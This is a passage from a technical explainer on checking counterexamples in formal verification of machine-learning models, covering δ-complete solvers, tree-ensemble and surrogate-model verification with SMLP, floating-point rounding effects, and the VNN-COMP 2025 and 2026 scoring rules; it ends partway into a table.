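Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that exact methods for polynomial formulas have very high complexity. If the formulas can also contain sines, no method can settle every query. Practical solvers therefore often work numerically. One common technique, interval constraint propagation, encloses each variable in an interval, bounds the values that the formula's expressions can take there, discards intervals that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest.

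A query that is only just unsatisfiable can keep such a solver splitting forever. For example, the property p(x) ≤ 0.1 is true, with equality at x = 1, so the query p(x) > 0.1 has no solution. On a small interval from 1 − h to 1, a solver that bounds each term separately finds that x³ is at most 1, 0.6x is at most 0.6, and −1.5x² is at most −1.5(1 − h)². These bounds add up to 0.1 + 3h − 1.5h², which is above 0.1 however small h becomes, so further splitting brings the total closer to 0.1 but never down to it.

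Gao and colleagues deal with this by changing what the solver has to decide. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

- **unsat**: the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat**: a slightly loosened formula, called the δ-weakening, has a solution.

The δ-weakening turns an equation f = 0 into |f| ≤ δ. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) gives the matching rule for inequalities, turning t > 0 into t > −δ. Any solution of the original formula also solves the loosened one. If only the loosened formula has a solution, the solver may correctly report either that the original has no solution or that the loosened one has a solution. Gao and colleagues proved that, with this change, a solver can always finish if every variable has a bounded range, even for formulas with sines and exponentials.

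With δ = 0.001, the query p(x) > 0.1 becomes p(x) > 0.099. The solver may now answer δ-sat and return x = 0.999, where p is about 0.0994. That input obeys the property, so it is not a counterexample. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014), which describes the δ-sat solver dReal, calls this a false alarm and notes that it reveals a fragile formula, one that a tiny change can make true or false. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage, arguing that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. That is reasonable for a physical system with tolerances, but less convincing if the engineer already allowed for those tolerances when setting the limit at 0.1. An unsat answer is a proof, while a δ-sat answer is a candidate that someone still has to check by evaluating p.

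The loosening can also make a query useless. For "p never decreases", the query p(a) > p(b) becomes p(a) − p(b) > −δ. Any equal a and b satisfy this, so the solver can answer δ-sat for every model, including those that never decrease. Requiring a drop of a definite size, say p(a) − p(b) ≥ 0.01, fixes this. With δ = 0.001, any pair the solver returns has a drop of at least 0.009. The loosening might also let a exceed b by 0.001, but p rises by at most 0.0006 over that distance, so a must be less than b and the violation is real.

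### Trees and forests

A decision tree compares its inputs with fixed thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble runs several trees on the same input and combines their numbers. A random forest averages them, and a gradient-boosted model adds them up.

*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model...* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) encodes a tree ensemble for a solver by writing each path through a tree as an if-then statement: if the input passes the tests along the path, the tree outputs the number at the path's leaf. The query combines these statements with the precondition, the negated postcondition and an equation that sums the trees' outputs. When each threshold applies to a single input, as it usually does, the formula needs only comparisons and sums.

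Consider two trees whose outputs the model adds, with x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1 and the property y ≤ 4:

- Tree A outputs 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.6, and 3 otherwise.
- Tree B outputs 2 if x₂ ≤ 0.3. Otherwise it outputs 5 if x₁ ≤ 0.5, and 0 if x₁ is larger.

| Tree A | Tree B | Inputs that reach both leaves | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x₁ ≤ 0.6, x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ > 0.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 0.6, x₂ > 0.3 | 1 |
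| 3 | 2 | x₁ > 0.6, x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | none | – |
| 3 | 0 | x₁ > 0.6, x₂ > 0.3 | 3 |

Adding the highest leaf of each tree would give 8, but no input reaches both leaves, because x₁ would have to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.5. The solver has to rule out such combinations, much as it rules out impossible combinations of ReLU states.

Suppose the solver returns (0.8, 0.1), where y = 5. Every input with x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.3 reaches the same two leaves and so has the same output. This one counterexample therefore shows that the property fails everywhere in that box, which is 12% of the square. In a ReLU network, by contrast, inputs with the same ReLU states can have different outputs. In the example network, x = 0.73 and x = 0.5 have the same states, but of the two, only x = 0.73 gives an output above the limit.

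The counterexample at (0.8, 0.1) does not reveal the larger violation at (0.2, 0.9), where y = 6. An engineer can find that violation by excluding the first box and running the query again. A third query, with both boxes excluded, returns UNSAT, so the two boxes make up the complete violation set, which covers 47% of the square.

This procedure becomes impractical for large ensembles. Sato and colleagues point out that 100 trees with two leaves each have 2^100 combinations of leaves, about 10^30. If the model has seven inputs, most of these combinations are impossible, because the trees' 100 thresholds can cut the input space into at most about 194 million boxes. That is still far too many to find one query at a time, and neighbouring boxes may differ in only one leaf of one tree.

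Sato and colleagues therefore use a coarser description. They start with one counterexample and grow a box around it. For each input variable in turn, the solver checks a thin slab next to the box, and if the slab contains any violation, the box expands to include the slab. When no slab contains a violation, the program looks for violations outside the box and starts again from any it finds. It also tries to cut away parts of each box that contain no violations. If the process finishes, every violation lies inside one of these boxes, which the researchers call violation ranges, but the boxes also contain many inputs that obey the property.

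One test used a gradient-boosted model that predicts house prices from seven inputs, with 100 trees of depth at most 3. Each input could take any value between its minimum and maximum in the training data. The solver proved in about a second that the predicted price is always below 10 million. It found violations of two other properties: that the predicted price is above 50,000, and that it is at least 500,000 for a house with a living-room size of at least 7,000. For the living-room property, finding the violation range took 822 solver calls and about 18 minutes. The range started at a size of 6,977, but the property applies only from 7,000, so the part below 7,000 contained no violations. Splitting the range reduced its volume by about a quarter.

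The purpose was to build an input filter that sends suspicious inputs to other software instead of the model. Such a filter mainly needs ranges that contain every violation, but because the ranges are coarse, it also diverts inputs the model would have handled correctly. An engineer who wants to know which inputs really fail needs the exact boxes. Model size limits both approaches. With a time limit of 24 hours, Sato and colleagues considered their method practical for up to about 200 trees with a depth below 5. Increasing the depth from 3 to 4 made the search take about 16 times as long for the living-room property and 76 times as long for the 50,000 limit.

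### SMLP and surrogate models

Engineers often fit a polynomial, tree or network to measurements of a physical system and then analyse this model, called a surrogate, in place of the system. Polynomial surrogates go back to the 1950s, when the statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson used them to search for good experimental conditions. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) documents the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover, a tool that fits one of these models to a table of measurements or simulation results, translates the model into a formula and passes queries about it to an SMT solver.

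*SMLP* (2024) reports that Intel has used the SMLP tool to analyse and optimise hardware designs, including analogue parts such as the transmitters and receivers that carry signals to peripheral devices. The developers released ten datasets from this work, five for receivers and five for transmitters, in *benchmarks intel* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2020). Each dataset describes a device with several parameters and a single output.

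SMLP divides a system's variables into inputs and knobs. Inputs take their values from the environment while the system is running. Knobs are set by the engineer during design, such as the thickness of a wire or the distance between two components on a circuit board. The engineer wants knob settings for which the system works with every permitted input. Manufacturing is never exact and parts age, so the system also has to work when the knobs are slightly off. The range of values around a setting for which the system must still work is called its stability region. For a single knob with a radius of 0.5, the stability region of the setting 3.0 runs from 2.5 to 3.5.

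Leaving out the bookkeeping, SMLP asks whether this formula is true:

there is a p such that η(p) holds, and for every p′ and x: if θ(p, p′) and α(p′, x), then φ(p′, x, M(p′, x)).

Here p is the chosen knob setting, and η(p) limits the settings the engineer may choose. The deviating setting is p′, and θ(p, p′) means that p′ lies in the stability region of p. The input is x, α defines the permitted inputs, M is the model, and φ is the postcondition. If α were contradictory, no input would be permitted, and the formula would hold for any permitted setting. SMLP therefore first checks that at least one permitted combination exists.

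In ordinary verification, a single counterexample refutes a property claimed for every input. The SMLP formula instead begins with "there is a p", so a counterexample at one setting refutes only the candidates for p that have to tolerate that setting. The engineer can then choose another p, and the whole claim fails only when no candidate is left.

Brauße and colleagues illustrate stability with a model that has one knob, p, from −2 to 2, and one input, x. When x is zero or negative, the output y is 0 for p ≤ 0 and equals p for p > 0. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 0 and the requirement is y ≤ 0. The setting p = 0 satisfies this for every x, but if p rises to 0.01, y becomes 0.01 and the requirement fails. An ordinary solver could return p = 0, which has no stability, or p = −0.5, which tolerates deviations of up to 0.5.

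A failure in the stability region does not imply that the chosen setting itself fails. In one of the manual's examples, an engineer sets two knobs to 7 and 6 and requires an output of at least −10. SMLP returns a counterexample with the knobs at 7.5 and 6.125 and the input at 1, where the output is about −58. The requirement therefore fails in the region around (7, 6), but the counterexample does not show whether (7, 6) would pass if the hardware matched it exactly. To find out, the engineer has to run the query again with a radius of zero.

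### The GearSAT loop

Brauße and colleagues report that the leading SMT solvers of the time, Z3 and CVC4, could not solve formulas of this kind directly, because of the combination of "there is" and "for every". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) extends δ-satisfiability to such formulas. SMLP instead uses an algorithm called GearSAT, which its developers introduced in *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2020). It breaks the formula into a series of ordinary queries:

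1. Find a candidate setting that meets the requirement. If none is left, stop: there is no stable solution.
2. Search the candidate's stability region for a setting that fails. If the solver returns UNSAT, stop: the candidate is a stable solution.
3. Otherwise, rule out every candidate whose stability region contains the failing setting, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a single knob ranges from 2 to 5 with a stability radius of 0.5, and the model fails at settings from 3.1 to 3.4. The solver first proposes 3.0, which works, but it then finds a failure at 3.2, inside the stability region of 2.5 to 3.5. Any candidate from 2.7 to 3.7 has 3.2 in its stability region, so GearSAT excludes them all, including settings such as 2.8 and 3.6 that themselves work. Next the solver proposes 3.8, whose region starts at 3.3. It finds a failure at 3.35 and excludes everything from 2.85 to 3.85. Then it proposes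 4.2, whose region runs from 3.7 to 4.7 and contains no failure, so 4.2 is the answer.

A failure excludes a symmetric interval of candidates only if the radius is the same everywhere. In the Intel application, the radius had to grow in proportion to the setting. With a radius of 10%, a failure at 3.2 excludes candidates from about 2.91 to 3.56. The interval extends further above 3.2 than below it because larger settings have to tolerate larger deviations.

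As described so far, the loop might never end, since each new candidate could lie only slightly outside the last excluded interval. GearSAT therefore widens each exclusion by a small distance, also called δ. With δ = 0.01, the failure at 3.2 excludes 2.69 to 3.71. Each rejected candidate then removes all settings within 0.01 of it, so the loop must end if the search range is bounded. However, GearSAT may miss a stable setting within δ of an excluded one, so its answer that no stable solution exists is slightly weaker than a proof. Any setting it accepts has still passed the full check in step 2.

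The same loop can find the best guaranteed performance by requiring the output to stay at or above some level T throughout the stability region. The search raises T when GearSAT finds a solution and lowers it when it finds none, until the gap between the highest T with a solution and the lowest T without one is as small as the user wants.

Each counterexample rules out only a box around itself, so covering the unsuitable settings can take a great many boxes when there are many knobs. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2021), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees*, ran GearSAT on six neural networks fitted to Intel hardware, with a limit of two days each. Using only the SMT solver, GearSAT finished none of them. On one network, it collected 1,110 counterexamples in that time, at an average of 97 seconds each.

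The researchers then added Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of a function from the points tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. This method searched for candidates and counterexamples, and the SMT solver ran only when that search found nothing. On the network with the 97-second average, finding a counterexample now took about 2 seconds. With Bayesian optimisation in both steps, GearSAT finished three of the six networks, taking from 9 minutes to about 2 hours and 20 minutes each. Whenever Bayesian optimisation failed to find a counterexample, the solver proved that none existed.

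### From the surrogate to the device

A counterexample on a surrogate shows that the fitted model fails at a particular point. That the device also fails there is a hypothesis until someone measures it. There is good reason to doubt it, because the solver can return any point in the permitted range, including points in regions with little training data. Brauße and colleagues note that there are usually few training points near the solutions SMLP finds, so the model may well be inaccurate there.

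The shape of the model can also make a violation look larger than it is. In the two-tree example, one counterexample refutes the property throughout a box covering 12% of the square, because the model's output is constant there. If the trees were a surrogate for a device, the box would only reflect where training happened to put the thresholds. The device's output might vary widely within the box, so a measured failure at (0.8, 0.1) would confirm a failure only at that point.

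SMLP uses such hypotheses to decide where to measure next. It uses what its developers call a stable counterexample, an input for which the model violates the property at every permitted knob setting in the stability region. Engineers then measure or simulate the device at several settings in that region, perhaps varying the input slightly as well. If the device fails at any of them, they have found a real counterexample and can stop. A wider region improves their chances of finding one, because the model doesn't have to predict the exact setting at which the device fails.

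If the device does not fail, the new measurements show where the model is wrong. SMLP adds them to the training data, with extra weight if the user wishes, then retrains the model and runs the query again. The model becomes more accurate in the regions that matter for the property, but it can remain inaccurate elsewhere.

Even if the model has no stable counterexample, the device may violate the property where the model is inaccurate. Brauße and colleagues suggest making the property stricter, for example by requiring y ≥ 3.01 instead of y ≥ 3, or shrinking the stability region, so that the solver also finds near-violations. An input where the model predicts 3.005 satisfies the original property, but a small model error could mean that the device violates it there, so it is a sensible place to measure next.

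## Whether the reported violation really occurs

When a verifier returns SAT, the natural next step is to run the model on the reported input. In the example network, this replay confirms the violation at x = 0.75. But a replay runs a particular program on a particular computer, and the verifier may have analysed something slightly different. The violation may exist only in the verifier's approximation of the model, or it may appear or disappear depending on how a computer rounds numbers. Sometimes the verifier reports the wrong input.

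### Valid on a named implementation

One trained model exists in several versions. The exact model is the formula evaluated with real numbers, without rounding. A verifier often replaces it with an approximation to compute bounds quickly. The deployed model is a third version, a program that reads the weights from a file and computes in rounded arithmetic.

A counterexample is valid for a named implementation, meaning a model file and the software, number format and hardware used to run it. For it to be valid, the number format must be able to represent the input exactly, the input must meet the precondition as written, and the output that the implementation computes must break the postcondition.

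Checking that a counterexample satisfies the precondition takes care, because rounding can push an input outside the permitted range. For example, if an input may be at most 0.1, the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, which is too large. This can easily happen because many counterexamples lie exactly on the edge of the range. Gradient search moves stray inputs back to the edge, and linear bounds reach their extremes at corners.

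The postcondition has the same problem when the margin is tiny. Suppose an exact solver returns x = 0.720000001 for the example network. In exact arithmetic y equals x here, so the output exceeds the limit of 0.72 by a billionth. The nearest 32-bit number to both this x and 0.72 is about 0.7200000286. If the program that checks the replay stores the limit in 32 bits, the output equals the limit and the violation disappears. If it stores the limit in 64 bits, the output exceeds the limit by about 0.00000003 and the check still finds a violation. At x = 0.75 the margin is 0.03, about a million times that difference, so rounding doesn't change the result.

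### Violations that exist only in the approximation

The example network also satisfies the looser property y ≤ 0.8, since its output never exceeds 0.75. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity computes that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.75) between 0 and 0.25. The largest output these ranges allow is 1 − 4·0 = 1, at x = 1, which gives the verifier a candidate counterexample.

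The branch-and-bound search for a violation of y ≤ 0.72 started from the same candidate. The network outputs 0 there, so the candidate is spurious, meaning the violation exists only in the approximation. The bound combined the highest value of one ReLU with the lowest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

A spurious counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds, either. The earlier search found a real violation after a spurious one. A verifier that has found only a spurious candidate must keep searching or return "unknown". The δ-sat results of numerical solvers must also be checked by replay.

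### Using spurious counterexamples to refine the approximation

A spurious counterexample is still useful, because it shows where the approximation is too loose. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, usually shortened to CEGAR, makes a loop out of this ("abstraction" here means an approximation that allows everything the model can do, and perhaps more):

1. Compute the approximation. If it satisfies the property, so does the model, and the search ends with UNSAT.
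2. Otherwise, take an input for which the approximation violates the property.
3. Run the model on that input. If the model violates the property too, report the counterexample.
4. If it does not, find out where the approximation went wrong for that input, tighten it there, and start again.

In the example, the approximation gave the correct value for ReLU(x) at x = 1, but gave 0 instead of 0.25 for ReLU(x − 0.75). All the error comes from the second ReLU, so the verifier splits it into its two cases. As the hand solution showed, the output is at most 0.75 in both cases, which proves that y ≤ 0.8.

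The earlier example had only one unstable ReLU to split. In a large network, a verifier may need to split thousands, and the order affects how long the proof takes. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that most branch-and-bound verifiers ignore the particular input at which the proof failed when choosing which ReLU to split. These verifiers usually favour a ReLU whose input has a wide range, or one that affects the output strongly on average.

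Their example has two ReLUs that affect the output equally. The input of ReLU A ranges from −2 to 18 and that of ReLU B from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split A. Suppose the spurious counterexample gives A an input of 8 and B an input of 0. The verifier's linear upper bound for A is 0.9z + 1.8, which is 9 at z = 8, where the true output is 8. For B the bound is 0.5z + 2, which is 2 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. B therefore contributes twice as much error at the counterexample, so splitting B helps more, although its range is less than half as wide.

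The DRG-BaB method computes such a gap for every ReLU that could still be either active or inactive. It also accounts for the direction in which each error pushes the result, because even a large error is harmless if it doesn't help the approximation violate the property.

The method needs a spurious counterexample for every region it fails to prove, and there may be thousands of regions at once. An exact linear solver would find the best one, but such solvers usually run on the CPU while a GPU computes the bounds, which would slow the method down. Gradient search is faster, but when it fails, it ends at an input that doesn't violate the property even under the approximation, so the result doesn't help decide what to refine. Li and colleagues instead use the linear bound that the verifier has already computed. As with a linear regression model, the sign of each coefficient determines which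 end of each input's range gives the worst value, so finding the candidate takes almost no computation.

They built the method into α,β-CROWN and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, where it needed fewer splits and less time than established branching rules. The method only improves speed, because any complete verifier that replays its candidate counterexamples already avoids reporting spurious ones, whichever ReLU it splits first. However, the verifier replays them in its own software, and the deployed program may compute a slightly different output.

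### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the consequences with a sum that has three terms:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1, but a program that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not for 16,777,217, so the program rounds the result of the addition back to 16,777,216. If it subtracts before it adds the 1, it gets 1. In 64-bit arithmetic it gets 1 in either order.

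Each node in a neural network adds up many products, often hundreds. The mathematical formula does not specify the order, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result in a program because of rounding. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many processing units and then combines their partial sums, in an order that may vary from one run to the next. The effect is larger in number formats with fewer bits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format developed for machine learning, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

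Most of these errors are tiny, and many cancel out. They can change the result of a replay only when the output is close to the limit, but a solver may return a counterexample with such an output unless the query requires a larger margin.

### Violations that exist only in the program

Rounding can also create violations that the exact model doesn't have. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use because it is cheap to compute:

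SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. The researchers' counterexample is the pair x₁ = 15 and x₂ = 15.00000286102294921875:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 15 | 15.00000286 |
| Input plus 1, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| Input plus 1, in 32 bits | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
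| SoftSign, in 32 bits | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The error starts with the addition. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart between 8 and 16, and twice as far apart between 16 and 32. Adding 1 to x₂ gives an exact sum above 16, halfway between two representable numbers. The computer rounds it up, which makes the denominator too large and the quotient too small. The exact function rises by about 0.00000001 between the two inputs, but the program's output falls by about 0.00000006.

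A verifier that reasons about real numbers would report that SoftSign never decreases, while a programmer who ran the two inputs would report that it does. Both would be correct, because the violation occurs in the program but not in the mathematical model.

One way to find such violations is to verify the program itself. General software verifiers can analyse C code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They made sure they knew the right answer to every problem in advance. For many of the smallest functions, they found it by trying every input, which is possible because a single 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion values.

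On average, a software verifier gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for C's mathematical library, whose functions may round differently from one system to another, but supplying explicit code for those functions hardly improved the results. The tools improved between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the problems. Still, engineers can't yet expect to replace a neural network verifier with a software verifier. A more practical approach is to find a counterexample with the neural network verifier and then run it in the deployed program.

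### Different results on different machines

The rules of VNN-COMP 2025 required a tool to report both the input and the output of each counterexample. Some tools left out the output, and others reported one that differed from what the organisers got by running the network on the same input in ONNX Runtime. Kaulen and colleagues write that the rules were ambiguous about this. They discarded all the reported outputs and recomputed them.

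For the first time, the organisers also found inputs that violated a property on the computer where the verifier ran but not on the computer where they checked them, because the two computers rounded differently. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results. One set, with zero tolerance, would count a counterexample only if the recomputed output broke the postcondition, and the other would allow an error of 1e-6.

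In the main track, each tool received credit for the same number of SAT answers under both rules, but the number of incorrect results differed. CORA is a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

| Tool | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance 1e-6 | UNSAT credited, zero tolerance | UNSAT credited, tolerance 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
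| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

A more lenient rule produces more errors because a valid counterexample makes every UNSAT answer to the same query an error. Suppose one tool reports an input whose recomputed output falls short of a violation by 0.0000005, and another tool answers UNSAT. The UNSAT answer stands under zero tolerance, but becomes an error with the tolerance because the organisers then accept the input. In the table, each tool's extra errors exactly match the UNSAT answers it lost.

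A tool loses 160 points for every such change: the 10 it had earned and a penalty of 150. α,β-CROWN came first under both rules, and NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA kept the next three places. NNV was fifth with zero tolerance but fell behind nnenum with the tolerance. Almost all of NNV's loss came from one set of 200 queries about image classifiers. It earned 1,900 points on that set with zero tolerance, more than any other tool, but its score there fell to −1,140 with the tolerance because 19 of its 190 UNSAT answers became errors.

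### The case for each rule

The strict rule checks the property as written, whereas a tolerance changes the property being checked. The example network satisfies y ≤ 0.75, because its output peaks at exactly 0.75. But a checker with a tolerance of 1e-6 would accept x = 0.75 as a counterexample, since the output there is within that tolerance of exceeding the limit. A tool that had correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues' main objection to tolerances is that relaxing the constraints in this way can turn an unsatisfiable query into a satisfiable one.

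The argument for a tolerance is that it seems harsh to reject an input because another computer rounded the last digit differently, when the input may really violate the property in the exact model or on the verifier's own hardware. Strict checking also lets wrong UNSAT answers stand, and the 2025 results suggest that this happened often.

All of SobolBox's 382 extra errors came from a benchmark with 1,080 queries about small networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN settled every query and found that the property held in 433. With zero tolerance, SobolBox received credit for 795 UNSAT answers on the same benchmark. Unless α,β-CROWN was wrong hundreds of times, at least 362 of those answers were incorrect. With the tolerance, the number of credited UNSAT answers fell to 413, which is far more plausible for a tool that bases such answers on sampling.

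The 2025 edition of SoundnessBench gives even clearer evidence, because each of its 50 queries contains a planted counterexample. With zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN received credit for finding a violation in all 50, but NeuralSAT also received credit for 12 UNSAT answers and CORA for 18, so contradictory answers to the same query both counted as correct. With the tolerance, all 30 UNSAT answers counted as errors.

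PyRAT, whose developers designed it to take rounding into account, lost two UNSAT answers on a benchmark of indoor images, and its score there dropped from 100 to about 69. We can't tell from the totals alone whether those two answers were wrong, or were correct but counted as wrong because of the tolerance.

### The rule in 2026

For the July 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues adopted a compromise that treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must meet the precondition exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed setup, using ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and Python 3.12 on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's developers chose. If the recomputed output violates the postcondition, the counterexample is correct and refutes any UNSAT answer to the same query. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool still earns its 10 points, but the counterexample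 does not refute other tools' UNSAT answers.

Under this rule, a tool that reported x = 0.75 as a violation of the property y ≤ 0.75 would earn 10 points, and so would a tool that proved the property. Rewarding both is strange, but it means that a tool never loses points for a correct proof because of a borderline input. However, a wrong UNSAT answer also goes unpenalized if the only known violations fall within the tolerance, which is a hundred times as wide as in 2025. The tolerance is also absolute, so it is more lenient for a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 than for one whose outputs run into the thousands.

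Using the same software for every check makes the verdicts repeatable, but ONNX Runtime rounds its results like any other program. The organisers acknowledge that the classification of an input very close to the limit may still depend on details of the calculation, and that the rule can't define validity independently of an implementation.

α,β-CROWN's winning score was 2,344.0 points, against 2,278.6 for vibecheck and 1,813.6 for PyRAT in third place. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT (a tool from the University of New South Wales), 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, and the tools, queries and rules had all changed since 2025, so the two years don't compare directly.

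The highest count by far was 955, for a new tool called Agate. On the collision-avoidance networks, several tools found 47 violations. Agate received credit for none of them and had 46 incorrect results, although the organisers accepted 85 of its UNSAT answers. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, in the code that prepared them for output. Agate may well have found real violations and then reported the wrong numbers. Running the network on the contents of each output file would have exposed the bug before the contest.

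### Exact models and deployed models

Rounding also affects UNSAT answers, and no replay can detect this. A verifier that handles its own rounding errors carefully can produce a correct proof about the exact model, but the deployed program computes a different function. Szász and colleagues prove that the guarantee need not cover the deployed program, even one that only adds constants. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't help, because the proof is still about the exact model.

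Their definition of a deployed property allows for hardware that adds numbers in a different order on each run. One input may then have several possible outputs, and the property holds only if all of them satisfy the postcondition. To guarantee this, a verifier must know the order in which the deployed program performs its operations or cover every order it might use. The researchers tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to cause incorrect verdicts, and all of the verifiers gave incorrect verdicts.

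Those networks were designed to make guarantees fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often guarantees fail for ordinary networks. If a verifier has proved that the output stays at least 0.1 below the limit, rounding errors of a millionth won't overturn the result. Guarantees with small margins are more doubtful, and Manino and colleagues cite research in which ordinary numerical differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs.

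A counterexample is easier to check against the deployed program than a proof, because an engineer can run the program on that one input. If the output breaks the postcondition, the violation is real in that program, whatever the verifier assumed about arithmetic. If it doesn't, the run is worth repeating on hardware whose results vary, because another run may break it. The violation may also exist only in exact arithmetic. For example, a classifier's correct class may score slightly below another class, but the program may round both scores to the same number.

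Engineers can avoid most of these borderline cases by adding a margin to the query. For the example network, using y ≥ 0.73 instead of y > 0.72 gives only counterexamples that exceed the limit by at least 0.01, far more than rounding could account for. Slightly shrinking the input range also keeps the input inside the precondition. However, an UNSAT answer to the stricter query does not rule out smaller violations. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware, which would reduce the guesswork in choosing these margins.

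### What to record

A report of a counterexample should give enough detail for readers to repeat the run, including the input at full precision. Nine significant decimal digits are enough to recover any 32-bit floating-point number, and seventeen are enough for any 64-bit one. With only six digits, both inputs in the SoftSign example would appear as 15.0000, and the report would not show the violation.

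The record should identify the exact version of the model, preferably with a checksum of the file, because retraining or converting a model changes its parameters. It should also give the name and version of the program that ran the model, the number format, any settings that affect the order of operations, and the type of processor. If the results vary, it should state how many times the engineer ran the model and how many of those runs showed the violation.

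Finally, the record should include the recomputed output and its margin. The violation on the example network has a margin of 0.03, so almost any computer will reproduce it. The margin in the SoftSign example is only 0.00000006, so a reader may need the same software and type of processor to reproduce the violation.

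## What one valid counterexample proves, and what finding none proves

If a replay confirms the violation, the property is false. The argument has three premises:

1. The property covers every input that meets the precondition.
2. This input meets the precondition.
3. The model's output on this input breaks the postcondition.

The conclusion doesn't depend on how likely the input is or how the model behaves on other inputs. Even a million passing tests would not weaken it, because the property allows no exceptions. It can be false only if one of the premises is false.

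### Testing the premises

A single failing input can't refute a requirement that tolerates some failures. The robot-arm network had a typical error of 2.4 centimetres. A requirement that the typical error stay below 3 centimetres allows a few much larger errors, so no single set of joint angles could refute it. The same is true of a requirement that 99% of inputs meet the postcondition.

A counterexample's input has to meet every part of the precondition. The braking property compares two speeds at the same grip. Suppose the model predicts a stopping distance of 51 metres at 80 km/h with a grip of 0.5, and 50 metres at 82 km/h with a grip of 0.6. This is not a counterexample, even though the predicted distance is shorter at the higher speed, because the grips differ.

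The output depends on the program that computes it. The SoftSign violation occurs in 32-bit arithmetic but not in the exact function, so it refutes the property only for the program. If any premise is wrong, the argument fails, although another input may still violate the property.

### What else follows from one counterexample

One counterexample usually refutes a family of properties. In the example network, x = 0.75 gives y = 0.75. This refutes every upper limit on y below 0.75, for any input range that includes x = 0.75. It does not refute weaker properties such as y ≤ 0.8, which holds for every x from 0 to 1.

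One counterexample doesn't show whether other inputs fail. Suppose the property is y < 0.75. The network outputs exactly 0.75 at x = 0.75 and less everywhere else, so x = 0.75 is the only input that violates the property. A second network, with all weights zero and a final bias of 0.75, outputs 0.75 for every x. The same input and output are a counterexample for this network too, but here every input fails. An engineer who sees only the counterexample can't tell which of the two networks it came from or estimate the violation rate.

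An engineer who knows a bound on the model's slope can sometimes conclude that inputs near a counterexample also fail. The output of the example network changes by at most 3 for each unit of x. At x = 0.75 it exceeds the limit of 0.72 by 0.03, so every x less than 0.03/3 = 0.01 away also violates y ≤ 0.72. The counterexample doesn't supply the slope bound. A large network may be so steep that the guaranteed distance is tiny, and a decision tree has no such bound because its output jumps.

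The counterexample also leaves the cause open. Each of these changes to the example network makes y ≤ 0.72 true for every x from 0 to 1:

| Change | y at x = 0.75 | y at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the second ReLU's threshold from 0.75 to 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Multiply the first ReLU by 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Subtract 0.03 from the output | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Any of the three constants could be the mistake. To choose between the repairs, the engineer needs to know what the output should be at other inputs. A counterexample for the original network also doesn't prove that a retrained one violates the property. In the table, x = 0.75 no longer violates it in any of the repaired networks. After retraining, the engineer has to replay the old input to see whether the violation remains, and run a new query to see whether retraining has created another one elsewhere.

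### Four ways a search can end

| Outcome | What it establishes | What the reader has to trust |
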